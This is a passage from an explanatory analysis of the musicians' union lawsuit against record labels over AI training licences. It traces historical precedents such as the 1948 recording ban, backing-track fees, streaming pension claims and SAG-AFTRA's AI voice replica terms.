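In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, whose Section 301 the AFM is now using to sue the labels. Another section made it a crime for a union to collect money from employers for work nobody had done, which made the fund illegal. The AFM began a second recording ban on January 1, 1948, which lasted most of the year. According to Time's *Pass That Peace Pipe*, both sides had wanted a deal all along but needed a legal way to make one. The union gave up royalties on records sold during the ban in return for higher rates afterwards, including 1% of the retail price of records that cost less than $1. The money went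 to a new trust outside the union's sole control, now called the Music Performance Trust Fund.

The Special Payments Fund dates only from 1964. By then, recording musicians in Los Angeles had formed a rival union, partly to protest how the AFM was spending the money their records earned.

Mars calls the first ban "an overwhelming success". DownBeat concludes that the companies had fought Petrillo "for nothing", but also presents the ban as part of a struggle in which time is on the side of new technology. Petrillo did not save live music from records, but he got the companies to accept that a technology that replaced musicians should help pay for them, and the trust still finances concerts. If AI payments went only to funds, players whose recordings had earned the money would complain, as earlier players did.

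### From banning a use to pricing it

In its complaint, the American Federation of Musicians traces its new-use clauses to "as early as the 1940's" but doesn't quote an early one. Today's clause covers records made since January 1954, though that doesn't show what the clause said in 1954.

The SRLA also covers an earlier technology that threatened musicians' work, the use of recorded tracks as backing for live shows. Article 7, in the 2017 text published by the American Federation of Musicians, generally forbids labels to supply tracks for this purpose, but allows it at concerts other than theatrical and classical ones if every absent musician is paid. Each gets $170 a show plus pension, or a lump sum of $5,000 for six months or $9,000 for a year. The six-month sum is cheaper for a tour of 30 shows or more. Article 7 thus pays particular musicians for letting a recording take their place,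 which is close to what the union wants for AI.

The contract treats synthesizers and computers differently. It counts anyone who operates one for a record as an instrumental musician, even if they make the music with a typing keyboard or a mouse. Read literally, this definition might entitle someone who types prompts into an AI music generator for a label's record to a session wage, but under it the musicians whose records were used to train the generator would get nothing.

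For downloads, the parties agreed on a percentage of the wholesale price. From January 2004, a label owed one-third of 1% on each download of a track after the first 10,000, and the rate rose to half of 1% in 2005. For a track downloaded 110,000 times in 2005, the label would owe the Special Payments Fund $350, assuming a wholesale price of 70 cents.

### Video games and foreign licences

At the July conference, Warner's lawyer told Judge Ramos that the rates for video games and foreign licences came from "a dissimilar dispute" about whether any AFM agreement applied to those licences, and that the dispute "was resolved at the bargaining table". The union quoted the passage in its September brief, and Music Business Worldwide reproduced it.

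Judging by the contract papers, the video game terms probably date from 2011 and the foreign rates from 2017, though the lawyer seemed to date both to 2009. In a letter of October 27, 2011, the AFM gave up its claims against the labels for music they had licensed to video games, consumer products and new media before a memorandum signed that day. On April 18, 2017, it gave up similar claims over foreign licences, mobile apps and low-fee film and television licences.

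Bargaining could be slow. In October 2011 the parties left the labels' proposals on low-budget licences and short online programmes for separate talks, which were supposed to start within 30 days of ratification. The rates for both appear in the 2017 contract, five and a half years later.

It was also costly for musicians with older claims. The 2011 letter let the union pursue a licensee only if the licensee had its own AFM contract requiring payment or the union had already demanded the money in writing. The 2017 letter let it pursue any licensee, but not the labels. In 1948, 2011 and 2017, the union got a rate for the future and gave up at least some of its older claims to payment. If the parties settle AI pay the same way, musicians could get nothing for the 2025 licences.

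SAG-AFTRA, the singers' union, had a similar dispute with the labels. It told members in its *2015 Sound Recordings Code Referendum Booklet* (2015) that the labels were withdrawing a "longstanding claim" that singers had no right to be paid for foreign licences. The AFM's 2017 contract has the same foreign percentages and maximum that the singers won in 2015. SAG-AFTRA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2018) raised some of those terms, and the AFM's later rose to match. On foreign licences, at least, the labels have settled with the singers first and then given the musicians the same numbers.

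In the labels' view, the parties have filled gaps in the contract by negotiating, and that is a fair description of what happened. The Warner lawyer's account also helps the labels. If the parties were arguing about whether an AFM agreement applied, they may both have assumed that the label owed nothing unless one did, which is how the labels read Article 21(a) today.

The AFM draws a more modest conclusion, that the parties treated the reach of existing union terms as disputed until they agreed on specific rates. The waivers support this, but they don't show that the labels ever accepted a duty to pay without a rate. The union has also conceded that no AFM agreement covers AI, whereas the earlier disputes were apparently about whether existing agreements covered the new use. Warner, for its part, can't get much help from a dispute that its own lawyer called dissimilar. On balance the history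 slightly favours the labels, if the lawyer's account is accurate. Nobody has tested that account with documents or witnesses, so the judge shouldn't rely on it to dismiss the case.

### The pension fund's suit over streaming

The labels and the musicians' side agreed on pay for streaming before there was much of a market, but they still ended up in court. In 1994 the labels promised the musicians' side 0.5% of certain receipts from digital transmissions, and both sides agreed to lobby for a change in copyright law that would make those receipts possible. Neither side firmly understood what the technology would involve, according to the American Federation of Musicians and Employers' Pension Fund's *Complaint* (2015).

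A 2012 agreement directed the streaming money to the pension fund. The fund began auditing the labels in January 2014 and concluded that they were paying nothing on streams outside the United States. In August 2015 it sued the labels in the same New York court where the AFM is suing now. It also claimed a share of income from temporary downloads abroad and from ringbacks, the songs callers hear while waiting for an answer. The labels had said they generally didn't dispute owing money on the foreign downloads, but only Sony seemed to have paid.

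The claim over foreign streams depended on how to read the 1994 agreement, which covered money that labels received "as a result of" the change in US copyright law. A label could argue that a US law doesn't produce income in Germany. The fund replied that the change had helped the labels obtain matching rights abroad through an international treaty. It also relied on a 2006 agreement that defined an audio stream as a transmission "in the U.S. and abroad".

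The fund found the same phrase in a January 2006 proposal from the labels, which the AFM had not accepted. It cited the proposal as evidence that the labels knew they owed money on foreign streams. In 2023, the AFM and the labels adopted a rule on withdrawn proposals that would restrict similar arguments about that year's talks.

The suit's dismissal was tied to the next labour contract. In a January 2020 letter, the AFM and the labels wrote that the timing of the dismissal had delayed the 2017 SRLA, which they agreed had taken effect on July 3, 2017. The letter doesn't give the terms of any settlement, but the contract bases its streaming formula on worldwide income, a formula the singers had already accepted in 2015.

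The formula gave musicians much less than the fund had claimed. SAG-AFTRA explained in its 2015 booklet that 0.36% of worldwide receipts was meant to equal the existing 0.5% of US receipts, and that the new payment could exceed the old one by at most 10%. Suppose a label earned $100 million from streaming, half of it in the United States:

| Basis for payment | Amount owed |
|---|---|
| 0.5% of US receipts only | $250,000 |
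| The 2017 formula | $275,000 |
| 0.5% of worldwide receipts, as the fund claimed | $500,000 |

Musicians won the principle that foreign streams count, but in this example they gained at most $25,000. They may also have received back pay, in which case they gained more than the formula shows.

The pension fund had a stronger starting point than the AFM has now, because the parties had agreed on 0.5% and disputed only which income it applied to. The labels can cite the 1994 deal as an example of the parties putting a number in the contract when they want to pay for an unfamiliar technology. But the deal also shows that labels can commit to a percentage before they know how large a market will be.

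Another AFM lawsuit over reuse also ended without a trial. The union had accused film studios, including Warner Bros. and Universal Studios, of wrongly reusing film soundtracks in other works. Kang (2016) reports in *Warner, Universal, Faz Exit Musicians' Union Soundtrack Row* that the parties resolved the case and the union agreed to drop it. Those studios are separate companies from the labels in the AI case.

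### What the singers agreed on AI

SAG-AFTRA's 2024 contract with the major labels includes AI terms, and the union's members approved it with 97.69% of the vote. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* deals mainly with a "digital voice replica", meaning a clone that a developer makes only from one singer's recordings and that listeners can readily identify as that singer. Samples, remixes, sound-alikes and voices blended from several people don't count.

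| Issue | What the singers' agreement requires | What the same wording would do for a session violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written consent for each project before the label releases a recording with a replica; an album counts as one project | Little, because few listeners could identify the player |
| Pay for replicas | Three "sides", the units in which the contract sets session pay, for a singer without a royalty deal; royalty artists follow their own contracts | The same payment, but only in the rare case of an identifiable clone |
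| Consent and pay for training | Nothing | Nothing |

The penalties for breaking the consent rule are limited. If a singer disputes that the label had consent, the label can avoid any further penalty by making a prompt, good-faith effort to withdraw the track. If it doesn't, an arbitrator can order it to stop distributing the track, but the singer's damages can't exceed the label's net revenue from the track.

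The agreement also covers artificial voices that don't imitate anyone in particular. If a label uses them in place of singers it would have hired, it must make the usual payments for streams and downloads. This rule applies only to tracks protected by US copyright, which generally requires a human author, so it may not cover the most automated recordings. A similar rule for instruments could help session musicians, since a label that replaced a string section with AI would still have to pay something. But it would apply only to the label's own releases, not to tracks that Suno's users make.

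If the label licenses one of these synthetic tracks for another medium, SAG-AFTRA can ask to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The AFM could use the words "if any" to show that the major labels know how to promise talks without promising money, whereas under Article 21(a) the company "shall pay". The comparison has limited value as evidence, because the labels agreed to the singers' clause with another union and long after the musicians' clause took shape.

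The singers' agreement has no term on training, so it doesn't set a price for the licences in the AFM's case. Singers might instead rely on an older rule in their contract. As SAG-AFTRA described it in 2015, a label that licenses a recording for a new medium must generally make the licensee promise to pay singers the rate for that medium. If the medium has no rate, that rule seems to have the same gap as Article 21(a).

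Singers would take such a dispute to an arbitrator, and they may have less time than the musicians. Under the 2018 memorandum, either side had to raise most claims within 12 months of when it knew, or should have known, about the event behind them. If that deadline still applies, the time to object to Universal's deal with Udio ran out in late October 2026, though SAG-AFTRA may have raised a claim privately before then.

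The singers' contract runs through December 31, 2026, and SAG-AFTRA doesn't appear to have announced a successor as of early December. The same labels may therefore be negotiating AI terms with singers and musicians at about the same time. If the labels follow past practice, the first union's settlement will heavily influence the other's.

### Film and television

Actors have also focused on the risk of being replaced by AI. On June 4, 2026, the day before the AFM sued the labels, SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a four-year contract with the film studios and streaming services, with 91.42% voting in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). The union's leaders say the contract protects members against synthetic actors (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). Such protections concern who appears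 in future productions, whereas the AFM's lawsuit is about licences for recordings that musicians have already made.

The AFM reached an agreement with the studios in 2024 and announced AI protections as one of its gains. The union evidently doesn't think those protections set a price for Suno and Udio, given its concession in court. A future film contract that set a payment for training AI on film scores could provide a rate to use under Article 21(a), at least for new licences.
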